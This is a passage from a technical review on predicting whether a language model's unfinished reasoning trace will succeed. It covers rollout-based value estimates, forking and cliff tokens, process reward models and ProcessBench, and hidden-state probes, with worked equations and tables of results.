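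No prediction made from the prefix can improve on its value, the chance of success from that point. The hidden states are computed from the prefix, so they don't help either. If two attempts both have a value of 0.7 and one succeeds while the other fails, the difference comes from the random draws the program makes after the prefix.

The ceiling on AUROC depends on how widely the chances of success are spread. *Risk prediction for individual patients* reports an AUROC of 0.83 when patients' risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 0.67 when they followed a bell curve, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 1. An AUROC of 0.70 partway through a trace might therefore come from a poor predictor of an outcome that is mostly settled, or from a perfect predictor of one that is still mostly open.

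At temperature 0 there are no random draws, so the chance of success, V_t, is either 0 or 1 from the beginning. A forecaster can then be wrong only because they don't know which it is, and finding out may take as much work as letting the model finish.

With ordinary sampling, intermediate chances of success seem to be common on problems of medium difficulty. Bulut took 148 partial traces from which some but not all of four continuations had succeeded, and ran four more continuations from each. Selecting traces by their first four results exaggerates how many have intermediate chances, but the new results are free of this bias. For 58% of the traces, the new continuations were again a mixture of successes and failures.

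### Estimating the value with rollouts

Nobody can calculate V_t exactly for a long trace, because this would mean summing over every possible continuation. Researchers instead estimate it from rollouts, by letting the model continue from the prefix several times and taking the fraction of final answers that match the answer key. Since the method requires an answer key, it is mainly a research tool and a source of labels for training models that score steps.

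If the true chance of success is V, an estimate from W independent rollouts has variance V(1 − V)/W, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes. The variance is greatest when V is 0.5. With eight rollouts, the standard error is then √(0.25/8), or about 0.18, so four successes out of eight could easily come from a true value of 0.35 or 0.65. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

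A partial trace that fails in all eight of its rollouts could still have a nearly one-in-three chance of success. If each rollout succeeds with probability V, all K rollouts fail with probability (1 − V)^K. *REIN* (2026) uses this to derive an upper bound on V when every rollout fails, 1 − α^(1/K), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For K = 8, the bound is 0.31.

| Rollouts | Standard error at V = 0.5 | Upper bound after no successes | Used at each prefix by |
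|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.53 | Bulut, at first |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.31 | Bulut, for unclear cases |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | *REIN*, from the bare problem |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Ko and colleagues |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Bachmann and colleagues |

Estimating V takes many more rollouts when V is low. Li considers a trace from which the model must still make several choices, and any wrong choice causes it to fail. With ten choices left and a 70% chance of getting each right, V is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. With twenty, V is about 0.0008, and the model would need around 1,250 rollouts on average to succeed once. The number of rollouts required grows in proportion to 1/V, so it rises exponentially with the number of choices left.

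Estimating the value at every token of a trace multiplies the computation again. If N rollouts start from each of T tokens and run on average for half the length of the trace, they generate about N·T²/2 tokens in total, or 32 million for 64 rollouts per token and a trace of 1,000 tokens. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors to analyse 1,610 traces, or about two and a half hours per trace, even though they stopped early when the estimate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

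### Finding the tokens where the outcome shifts

Resampling takes a lot of computation, but it is the most direct way to find where in a trace the likely outcome changed sharply. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied it to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions from each. For each question, they first had the model write one response, always taking the most probable token. At every position in this response, they tried each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from it, and recorded the final answers. Analyzing each response this way took about a million tokens.

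One question was about an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the response reached her name. Once the model had written "Mia", nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Some other forks were harder to explain. In a word problem about electricity use, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 27% of responses to grade-school math problems and 63% of those in a task of joining the last letters of names, but in none of the responses about coin flips.

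With 30 continuations per alternative, some of the apparent change between tokens was bound to be noise. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much. They used 1.77 billion tokens to resample two 8-billion-parameter models' responses to 100 multiple-choice questions. With 20 continuations, the share of each answer fluctuated from token to token. With hundreds, the shares changed smoothly except at a few forks, where the sharp changes remained. The noise was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected from sampling alone. Most tokens in these responses therefore hardly changed the outcome.

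This makes it possible to sample less. The method in *Forking Fast* looks for abrupt changes (forks) and averages the estimates at neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations per position, this improves accuracy about as much as tripling the number of continuations. Resampling at fewer positions also uses fewer tokens, but it can miss a fork. Near forks, the error more than doubled when the spacing increased from 4 tokens to 16. At the largest forks, averaging was slightly less accurate than using the raw estimates. The tests covered only short responses with a handful of possible answers.

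Ko and colleagues looked for harmful tokens. They define a cliff token as one where the estimated value falls by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise, which in practice is at least 0.18. They used seven models and three mathematics benchmarks. To check that cliffs matter, they took failed traces and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, the success rate was 60% before the cliff token and 23% after it. Still, 32.4% of the traces with a cliff reached the correct answer. In one of these traces, the value fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

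However, some of the cliffs can't be real. Between 9% and 48% of them, depending on the model, are at tokens that the model was at least 99% certain to write. Nearly all rollouts from just before such a token contain it, so the value before and after can differ by at most 0.01. (Li proves that, in general, writing a token of probability π can't change the value by more than 1 − π.) A measured drop of 0.18 at such a token must come from noise or some other flaw in the measurement. A trace has hundreds of tokens, and a false cliff can appear at any of them. Training a model to avoid the cliffs at near-certain tokens improved its accuracy less than training it to avoid the others. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the model's certainty, but false cliffs may also help explain it.

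Li's bound also offers a way to narrow the search using only the model's next-token probabilities. There is no need to run rollouts at positions where one token was nearly certain. Rollouts are still necessary where several tokens were plausible, because the alternatives may just be different wordings of the same step.

Whole sentences are a more natural unit for long reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used one right and one wrong trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They ran 100 rollouts from each sentence and measured its importance by comparing the final answers from rollouts that kept it with those from rollouts that replaced it with something different in meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier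 work had the largest effects. Calculations mattered less, perhaps because an earlier plan had already made them almost inevitable.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model was at first working towards 20, and the success rate of its rollouts declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the success rate rose sharply. This change showed up in the continuation value, but making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 would have missed it, because the model had not yet calculated anything.

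### Continuing or starting again

The value can rise without any breakthrough in the reasoning, because rollouts usually have a token limit and the remaining work can become short enough to fit within it. Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens and each rollout may use 1,000. Rollouts from the start will fail, while rollouts from token 2,500 will succeed, even if every step was routine.

Bulut designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. It tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems from the MATH benchmark chosen for their intermediate difficulty. This gave 178 pairs of a problem and a model, which Bulut calls cells. In each cell, the model wrote one trace of up to 16,384 tokens. Bulut cut the trace at a series of points from token 16 to token 8,192 and sampled four continuations from each cut, with 1,024 tokens for further reasoning and 512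 for the answer.

The control was to start the same problem afresh, with limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and four attempts at each. A prefix of 3,072 tokens with 1,024 more to spend could then be compared with a fresh attempt that had 4,096 tokens in all. The advantage of the prefix is the difference between the two success rates:

advantage(t) = success rate from the prefix with B more tokens − success rate from scratch with t + B tokens.

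Bulut counted a cell as prefix-limited if continuations from some cut succeeded at least 75% of the time, with an advantage of at least 0.5, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not reach 75%. The prefix in such a cell would contain something the model could not readily reproduce. Only one of the 178 cells qualified.

| Result | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant: continuations reach 75% within the first 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
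| Budget-limited: fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens reach 75% | 33 | 4 |
| Prefix-limited | 0 | 1 |
| No crossing: continuations reach 75%, but without an advantage of 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Terminal: continuations reach 75% only at the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Unsolved | 29 | 55 |

Two other cells had an advantage of at least 0.5, but fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens solved them too. On an earlier set of problems, Ministral-3 seemed to have clear breakthroughs midway through its traces, but when Bulut raised the limit on continuations to 4,096 tokens, it could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens.

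The fresh attempts also showed that Ministral-3 mostly needed more tokens, while extra tokens did little for Gemma-4, at least within the range tested. Among problems in the largest group that were not solved instantly, the share that Ministral-3 could solve from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 19%, 45% and finally 79% with 8,192. For Gemma-4, it stayed between 10% and 12%.

Bulut's closest comparison used 13 Ministral-3 cells where continuations had reached 75% success only at the last cut and had done well again in a repeat. In nine of them, the prefix could be compared with fresh attempts at the same token total, either directly or by interpolating between two token limits. Continuing from the prefix had the higher success rate in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. The other four cells needed fresh attempts with 9,216 tokens, which Bulut didn't run. Compared with fresh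 attempts at 8,192 tokens, the prefix did better in two of those cells and tied in two. Yet fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13 cells and matched the prefix's success rate in nine. Bulut concludes that a long prefix mostly saves computation and rarely makes an otherwise unreachable solution reachable.

The absence of drift means that, at equal total tokens, the average prefix has no advantage over starting again. A fresh attempt with a limit of 4,096 tokens has to write its own first 3,072 tokens and then has 1,024 left, so its chance of success is the average chance from all the prefixes the model might have written, counting any attempts that finish early. The nine wins must therefore come from prefixes that were better than average. Bulut selected these cells because their continuations did well, so the wins don't show that the model should always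 continue.

The same argument supports the idea that a prefix saves computation. After 3,072 tokens, an average prefix with 1,024 tokens left is as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt with 4,096, but needs only a quarter as many new tokens. An operator should start again only if the prefix is far enough below average to outweigh this saving, and judging that requires an estimate of V_t.

It also shows why prefix-limited cells had to be uncommon on hard problems. If fresh attempts succeed 5% of the time, at most one prefix in 15 can have a value of 0.75 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 5%. Bulut examined one trace per cell, so would usually have missed a rare but valuable prefix. The result is good evidence that ordinary traces from these models seldom contain a decisive breakthrough, but much weaker evidence about the rare trace that solves a problem the model nearly always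 fails.

This average doesn't have to hold for prefixes from a stronger model. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the start of stronger models' traces, and as little as 20% of a trace significantly improved the weaker models' results on problems they had previously failed to solve. Even Qwen3-0.6B benefited from the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. A prefix can therefore contain an insight that a model can use but would rarely find by itself.

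Bulut's experiment tested two small models, compressed to save memory, on a single mathematics benchmark. Most of the success rates come from only four or eight attempts, and Bulut compared token counts, not time or energy. Larger models trained extensively to reason might have more genuine breakthroughs, and Bulut proposes repeating the experiment on one.

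## Whether a step is valid and whether the run will succeed

Calling an unfinished trace "good so far" can mean that the model will probably reach the right answer, which the continuation value measures, or that the model has made no mistakes yet. Usually both are true or neither is, but one can be true without the other. Researchers have trained scorers for each, often under the same name.

### One equation, four traces

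Suppose a model has to solve 3(x − 2) = x + 4, where the answer is x = 5. Here are four traces it might write.

| Trace | Steps | Invalid steps | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3x − 6 = x + 4; 2x = 10; x = 5 | none | 1 |
| Corrected error | 3x − 2 = x + 4; 2x = 6; x = 3; check: 3(3 − 2) = 3 but 3 + 4 = 7, so expand again; 3x − 6 = x + 4; 2x = 10; x = 5 | the first | 1 |
| Cancelling errors | 3x + 6 = x + 4; 2x = 10; x = 5 | the first two | 1 |
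| Dead end | x = 3x − 10; x = 9x − 40; x = 27x − 130; and so on until the token limit | none | 0 |

In the trace with cancelling errors, the model first gets the sign of the 6 wrong. Moving the 6 to the other side should then give 2x = 4 − 6 = −2, but the model adds it and gets 2x = 10. This second error raises the chance of success, because without it the model would reach x = −1 and get the right answer only if it checked its work.

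In the dead end, the model rearranges the equation to x = 3x − 10, then repeatedly replaces the x on the right with 3x − 10. Every line is true, and collecting the x terms in any of them would give the answer. But if each substitution makes another one more likely, each valid step lowers the chance of success.

The corrected error shows that "valid" also needs a definition. The step 2x = 6 follows from the line before it, but that line is wrong. We could ask whether a step follows from the previous line, or whether the working still contains an error that the model hasn't fixed. After the check and the new expansion, the working contains no such error, although the first step is still wrong.

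### Four ways to label a step

A process reward model is trained to score the individual steps of a trace. The idea comes from work on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained models to solve word problems, with feedback either on each step or only on the final answer. Both kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer accuracy, as *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) instead used a scorer to choose among several finished solutions. *StepWiser* (2025) reports that a scorer trained on steps did this significantly better than one trained on outcomes.

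A score's meaning depends on the labels it is based on. For Lightman's dataset, PRM800K, people judged the steps of each solution, stopping at the first error. Their labels show whether those steps were valid, but not whether the model would have recovered from the error. They are also expensive to collect.

*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced human labelers with rollouts, so nobody has to read the steps to label them. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that a language model called the completer generates several rollouts from the end of each step. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach a correct answer, which estimates the completer's continuation value. The hard label is 1 if any rollout is correct and 0 otherwise.

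*OmegaPRM* (2024) uses rollouts to search for the first error in a failed trace. It starts in the middle. If any rollout from there succeeds, it assumes the error comes later and searches the second half in the same way. Otherwise it searches the first half. A 64-step trace takes about six checks. But suppose the model makes an error at step 5 and would still have a good chance of noticing it at any point up to step 40. The search will end near step 40, where rollouts stop succeeding, which is closer to the unrecoverable step than to the first invalid one.

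Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the label should be the change in the chance of success across the step:

change at step t = value after step t − value before step t.

A step can be scored by subtracting the chance of success before it from the chance after it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the advantage. Without the subtraction, a step that lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 scores higher than one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, only because it started from a better position.

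The change in continuation value averages zero over the steps the model might write. Setlur and colleagues show that adding it to the usual reward for right answers leaves the model's training update the same. They therefore measure the change under a different model, the prover, which should be neither too weak nor too strong. One simple prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 0.05 to 0.20. The prover's probability of success rises by 0.15 with one attempt and by 0.40 with four. With 64 attempts it rises by only 0.04, because the prover would almost certainly succeed with or without the step.

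They tested the idea on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A search guided by the resulting scorer was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome scorer.

The trace with cancelling errors shows how the labels differ. Suppose the chance of success is 0.90 at the start, 0.20 after the first step, 0.95 after the second and 1 after the third. The chance after the first step is above zero because the model sometimes checks its answers.

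| Step | Human label | Hard label from 8 rollouts | Expected soft label | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 6 = x + 4 | wrong | probably 1 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 2x = 10 | none (annotator has stopped) | 1 | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| x = 5 | none | 1 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The hard label will most likely mark the first error as correct, because at least one of the eight rollouts from the first step will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. All three rollout labels reward the second error. In the dead end, a true equation can get the label 0. If the value has fallen to 0.05, this happens with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, the chance that all eight rollouts fail.

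### ProcessBench and the effect of the labels

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether a scorer can find invalid steps. Experts marked the earliest error, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. The experts didn't label later steps, since it is unclear whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong line counts as correct.

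A scorer must identify the first wrong step or mark the whole solution correct. A process reward model's answer is the first step it scores below a threshold, a rule *LSR-Ben* (2026) describes for a similar test. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so a scorer that marks every solution correct gets 0.

People with doctoral-level training can disagree about whether a step is valid, even when they have the reference solution. In the hardest of the four subsets, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept in the test. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mainly because no three of five experts agreed, so the remaining cases are clearer than average.

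Among solutions that reached the right answer, the share with flawed working was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% for the two intermediate subsets, and 51.8% for the hardest. On hard problems, then, a right answer can be a poor guide to whether the steps are valid. The solutions came from twelve open models available in 2024, so the figures may be different for current models.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares scorers trained on different labels. It tests each scorer on ProcessBench and on picking the best of eight solutions, where only the final answer counts.

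| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy with best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another model's judgement of each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two tests give opposite rankings. We would expect this if scorers trained on rollout labels learn to recognise likely successes and those trained on human labels learn to recognise mistakes. But the differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote got 66.2%.

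*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger contrast between two scorers trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model. One was trained on human step labels, and the other on the final outcome label applied to every step. The scorer with human labels had an F1 of 56.6 on ProcessBench, against 37.6 for the other. Each scorer then guided a search on competition mathematics problems, which repeatedly extended four prefixes in eight ways each and kept the four with the highest scores. The search reached 75.2% accuracy with the outcome-label scorer and 59.8% with the human-label scorer. The two scorers also learned from different solutions, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a search depends on finding promising prefixes, and a scorer that only detects mistakes can't distinguish a dead end from a short route to the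 answer.

The labels also affect how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, multiplying them makes sense, because a sound solution needs every step to be valid. A continuation value already takes the rest of the trace into account, so multiplying these values would count the same risks more than once. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that for scorers trained on rollouts, the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum. For scorers trained on human labels or model judgements, the product and the minimum worked better.

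### Reasoning state propagation

Many process reward models assume that a trace stays wrong after its first error. Gan and colleagues instead let it move between a good state, in which the current working has no unresolved error, and a bad state, in which it has one. For each step t, a network estimates the probability α_t that the step would turn a good state bad (a break) and the probability β_t that it would turn a bad state good (a repair). Together they form the matrix

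M_t = [1 − α_t, α_t ; β_t, 1 − β_t],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The first row applies if the state before the step was good, and the second if it was bad. Let p_t be the pair of probabilities (good, bad) after t steps. A trace starts in the good state, so

p_t = (1, 0) · M_1 · M_2 · … · M_t.

Take the start of the corrected error, 3x − 2 = x + 4, and suppose the network gives it a break probability of 0.8. Then p_1 = (0.2, 0.8). To keep the example short, let the second step be the check and the new expansion, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9. The probability of a good state is now

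0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91.

If repairs were impossible, it would be 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and could never rise again.

Human labels train the method's state at intermediate steps, while outcome labels train the final state and, through the product, also affect the estimates for earlier steps. Each score uses only the prefix, so this is an in-process evaluation. The method's F1 on ProcessBench was 65.8, and accuracy in the guided search averaged 72.2% over two benchmarks. Removing repairs from the method lowered the F1 by 1.3 points and search accuracy by 3.3 points. The smaller loss on ProcessBench makes sense, because the task there is to find the first error, and information about a later repair helps little with that.

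PRM800K has almost no labels after the first error, so the network must learn about repairs mostly from final outcomes. If two errors cancel, the outcome label trains the network to treat the trace as having ended in a good state, even though the model never repaired anything. Gan and colleagues used training data that another model had filtered, which should make such cases less common.

The learned probabilities are also hard to take literally. α_t and β_t added up to about 0.91 at the median step, although both should usually be close to 0 because most steps presumably neither break nor repair anything. With a sum that high, changing the probability of a good state before the step from 0 to 1 would raise the probability after it by only 0.09. The network apparently estimates the state largely from scratch at each prefix.

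### Scorers that read ahead

ProcessBench contains finished solutions, so a scorer can read past the step it is judging. If it does, a high F1 isn't evidence that it can judge reasoning in progress. The table includes some *generative verifiers*, which write out an analysis before giving their verdict.

| Scorer | Reads | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | prefix | 31.5 |
| Reasoning state propagation, 4B | prefix | 65.8 |
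| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | prefix | 73.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B (generative) | prefix | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B (generative) | whole solution | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | prefix | 78.3 |
| o1-mini (generative) | whole solution | 87.9 |

The highest score belongs to o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, which had no special training for this task. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who trained it only on solutions where rollouts and a judging model placed the first error at the same step. (Gan and colleagues measured 70.5 for the 7B version, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.)

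In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) let their scorer see the steps that follow the one it is judging, because an exploratory step may look like a mistake until the trace uses it. In their analysis, a scorer pointed to the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without access to later steps and in 15.7% with it. Removing the later steps lowered the F1 of the 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM from 72.3 to 56.3.

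The 16-point drop may mostly reflect how much GPRM itself depends on later steps, rather than how much hindsight helps in general. GenPRM and the 7B Qwen scorer read only the prefix, yet they do slightly better than this version of GPRM does with the whole solution.

Later steps don't exist yet during a run, so to use GPRM in a search, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues had the model complete each of eight candidate steps into a full solution before scoring it. This used 71.7% more tokens and raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 55.0%. It complies with the rule about time because the model generates the completions from the prefix. But each completion is in effect a single rollout, so the score is based on one possible continuation, which may differ from the actual one.

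### Long traces and corrected errors

The solutions in ProcessBench average only five to nine steps, and longer traces give a step scorer more chances to reject a valid step. Step scorers often rate a solution by its worst step, so a single mistaken rejection is enough to fail it. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently of each other, it will approve 82% of flawless solutions with 10 steps but only 13% of those with 100.

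Lee and colleagues prove a more general version of this under certain assumptions. A step scorer's expected error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a scorer that judges the whole solution has a bound that doesn't depend on length. They then compared scorers on exam questions in 14 subjects. A generative verifier that judged whole solutions did best overall, and one that went step by step did worst. The step-by-step verifier's advantage over a majority vote tended to be smaller in subjects with longer solutions (correlation −0.61). In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, scorers trained on steps did well. The labels for the 14 subjects came from another model, so bad labels may explain some of the step scorers' weakness there.

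Lee and colleagues also looked at the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. Step scorers often rejected these solutions, and larger scorers did so more often. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to notice that the model recovered. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had used the same 521 solutions but counted a scorer as right if it found the flawed step. Averaged over the four subsets, their best scorer found it 58.1% of the time, and most others less than 30%. A scorer that rejects such a solution is wrong about whether the run will succeed, but it may have correctly judged a step invalid.

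It also isn't clear that these solutions are all recoveries, although Lee and colleagues assume they are. Some may contain errors that cancel out, or a step that the model never justified, and ProcessBench doesn't record which of these happened. Models may correct errors less often than their long traces suggest. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning that leads to a model's first candidate answer from the reflection that follows. It finds that training on traces with more reflection helps mainly by making the first answer right more often, not by teaching the model to correct errors.

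Long traces also branch, and an error in an abandoned branch may not matter. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned each finished trace into a graph of which steps build on which. They had a language model compare the quality of pairs of traces and trained a scorer on its preferences. All the training traces had correct answers, so the scorer couldn't simply learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Using it to choose among attempts still raised accuracy by up to 19.3%. This suggests that good reasoning and success tend to go together, although the criteria also favoured concise traces, and shorter traces are often more likely to be right anyway.

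### Which one to measure

If someone only needs the answer and can check it, the steps that led to it hardly matter. A model looking for a factor of a large number can guess, make mistakes and repeat itself, because one division will confirm the result. Setlur and colleagues similarly argue that, in search and training, a model may have to write trivial or even incorrect steps before it discovers the answer, and that penalising those steps could prevent it from getting there.

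A proof is different because the reasoning itself is the result. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge proofs, giving credit only if they also locate and explain the errors correctly. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a balanced F1 of 65.1 and was right about only 55.8% of the invalid proofs. These proofs were complete, so judging unfinished ones may be harder.

Validity also matters if the same reasoning will be used elsewhere. *PRIME* (2026) describes a solution that uses the formula for a circle's circumference, 2πr, to calculate its area. With a radius of 2, the circumference and area are both 4π, so a reward for the right answer would reinforce the wrong formula. Nwadike and colleagues warn that a model may also remember the right answers instead of deriving them if the test questions were in its training data.

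When nobody can check the answer, a forecast of success can't be tested against the outcome, though a forecaster trained on other problems might still work. A reader can still examine the steps, but this is harder outside mathematics because people in other fields often disagree about what counts as a good step. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automatic verifiers agreed less with human labels on an agent's process than on its outcome, and attributes this to process judgements being more subjective. Lee and colleagues recommend judging whole solutions in medicine and law, where reliability matters most. However, they measured reliability by correct answers to exam questions, which is not enough for a doctor who has to justify a treatment.

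The validity of the steps so far is a poor guide to whether an operator should stop an unfinished run. Even a perfect checker would approve every step of a run that reaches a dead end through valid reasoning, and it would reject a run whose first step is wrong even if the model later corrects the error.

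## Reading future success from hidden states

An operator deciding whether to continue a run needs an estimate of its continuation value. Rollouts can provide one, but they require an answer key and take too much compute to use at every step. Once trained, a probe needs no answer key and adds little compute, because the model already computes its hidden states and turning one of them into a forecast takes far less work than generating another token.

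### What an outcome-trained probe estimates

Researchers train such a probe by giving every prefix of a finished trace that trace's outcome label. Suppose many prefixes produce the same hidden state h, and a share m of them go on to succeed. If the probe outputs p for this state, its average penalty is

−m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = m. The ideal probe therefore outputs the average outcome given the hidden state:

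m(h) = E[Y | h_t = h] = E[V_t | h_t = h].

The second equality holds because the outcomes from each prefix average to its continuation value. The output equals V_t only if the hidden state keeps everything in the prefix that is relevant to success. Suppose two equally common kinds of prefix produce the same state, but their values are 0.9 and 0.3. The best possible output for both is 0.6. This forecast is calibrated, since 60% of these traces succeed, but it differs from the true value by 0.3 in each case.

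Most probes read the hidden state of only one token at one layer, and a single hidden state can easily leave out relevant information. The model can use the hidden states of all earlier tokens when it writes its next token, so the latest hidden state doesn't have to contain everything.

Using squared error, we can split a probe's mistakes into three parts:

average of (Y − p)² = average of V_t(1 − V_t) + average of (V_t − m(h))² + average of (m(h) − p)².

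The first part comes from the random draws after the prefix, which no forecaster can predict. The second comes from information missing from the hidden state. The third comes from the probe, whose formula may be too simple or whose training data may be too small. A trace with 10,000 prefixes has only one outcome, so it provides far less training data than 10,000 independent examples. In the example above, the three parts are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.

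Several studies of these probes ran their models at temperature 0, where V_t is always 0 or 1 and the first part disappears. A forecast of 0.7 then means that 70% of the problems with similar hidden states end in success, and doesn't describe any randomness in the model.

### Before the first token

The earliest possible forecast uses the hidden state at the end of the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for trivia questions it answered correctly, then did the same for questions it got wrong. They scored each new question by where its hidden state fell along the line through the two averages.

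On other trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. But a baseline that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, did better for five of the six models. The hidden states did better when the topic changed. For questions about which country a city is in, the direction learned from trivia had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text baseline.

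A direction trained on trivia questions failed to predict success on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Success in mathematics may still be predictable, because directions trained and tested on the same dataset worked reasonably well. The failure was in the transfer from trivia. The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 85% of them with written reasoning and 9% without, so the models in the trivia study were probably answering with little or no written reasoning.

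Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 on three mathematics benchmarks. A classifier based on the question's words reached 0.64, and one based on its length reached 0.61. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone (0.73) scored higher than the linear probe (0.68). On programming problems, the word-based classifier came much closer to the probe.

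One experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, which can reason with low, medium or high effort. The model attempted each problem five times, and a linear probe predicted whether its most common answer would be right. As effort increased, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This makes sense if, with more effort, more of the outcome depends on what the model works out after reading the question.

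The fall to 0.64 is uncertain because one of the three benchmarks in the average, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the model failed just two of them at high effort. A third of the average therefore depends on how the probe ranked two failures. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the figure to 0.76. However, a separate test on 2,975 competition problems showed a similar decline, with the rank correlation between the probe's forecast and the model's success rate falling from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The correlation for a probe that predicts how difficult people find the same problems stayed at about 0.83.

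A forecast made before the first token can help choose which model should attempt a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options, counting the three effort levels separately. For each problem, they chose the option with the highest forecast after subtracting a penalty for cost. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the best option's 92% accuracy at about 30% of its cost.

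### In the first tokens and steps

The prefix gains information as the model writes, so a perfect forecaster could only improve on average, though actual probes don't always improve. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 10,000 solutions for each combination of model and dataset. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The baseline was BERT, an older language model, trained to classify the same text.

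| Model and problems | Before first token | 10% of trace | 50% | 90% | Finished | BERT, before first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama, Chinese school exercises | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 66.2 |
| Mistral, algebra | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 60.1 |
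| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 68.8 |
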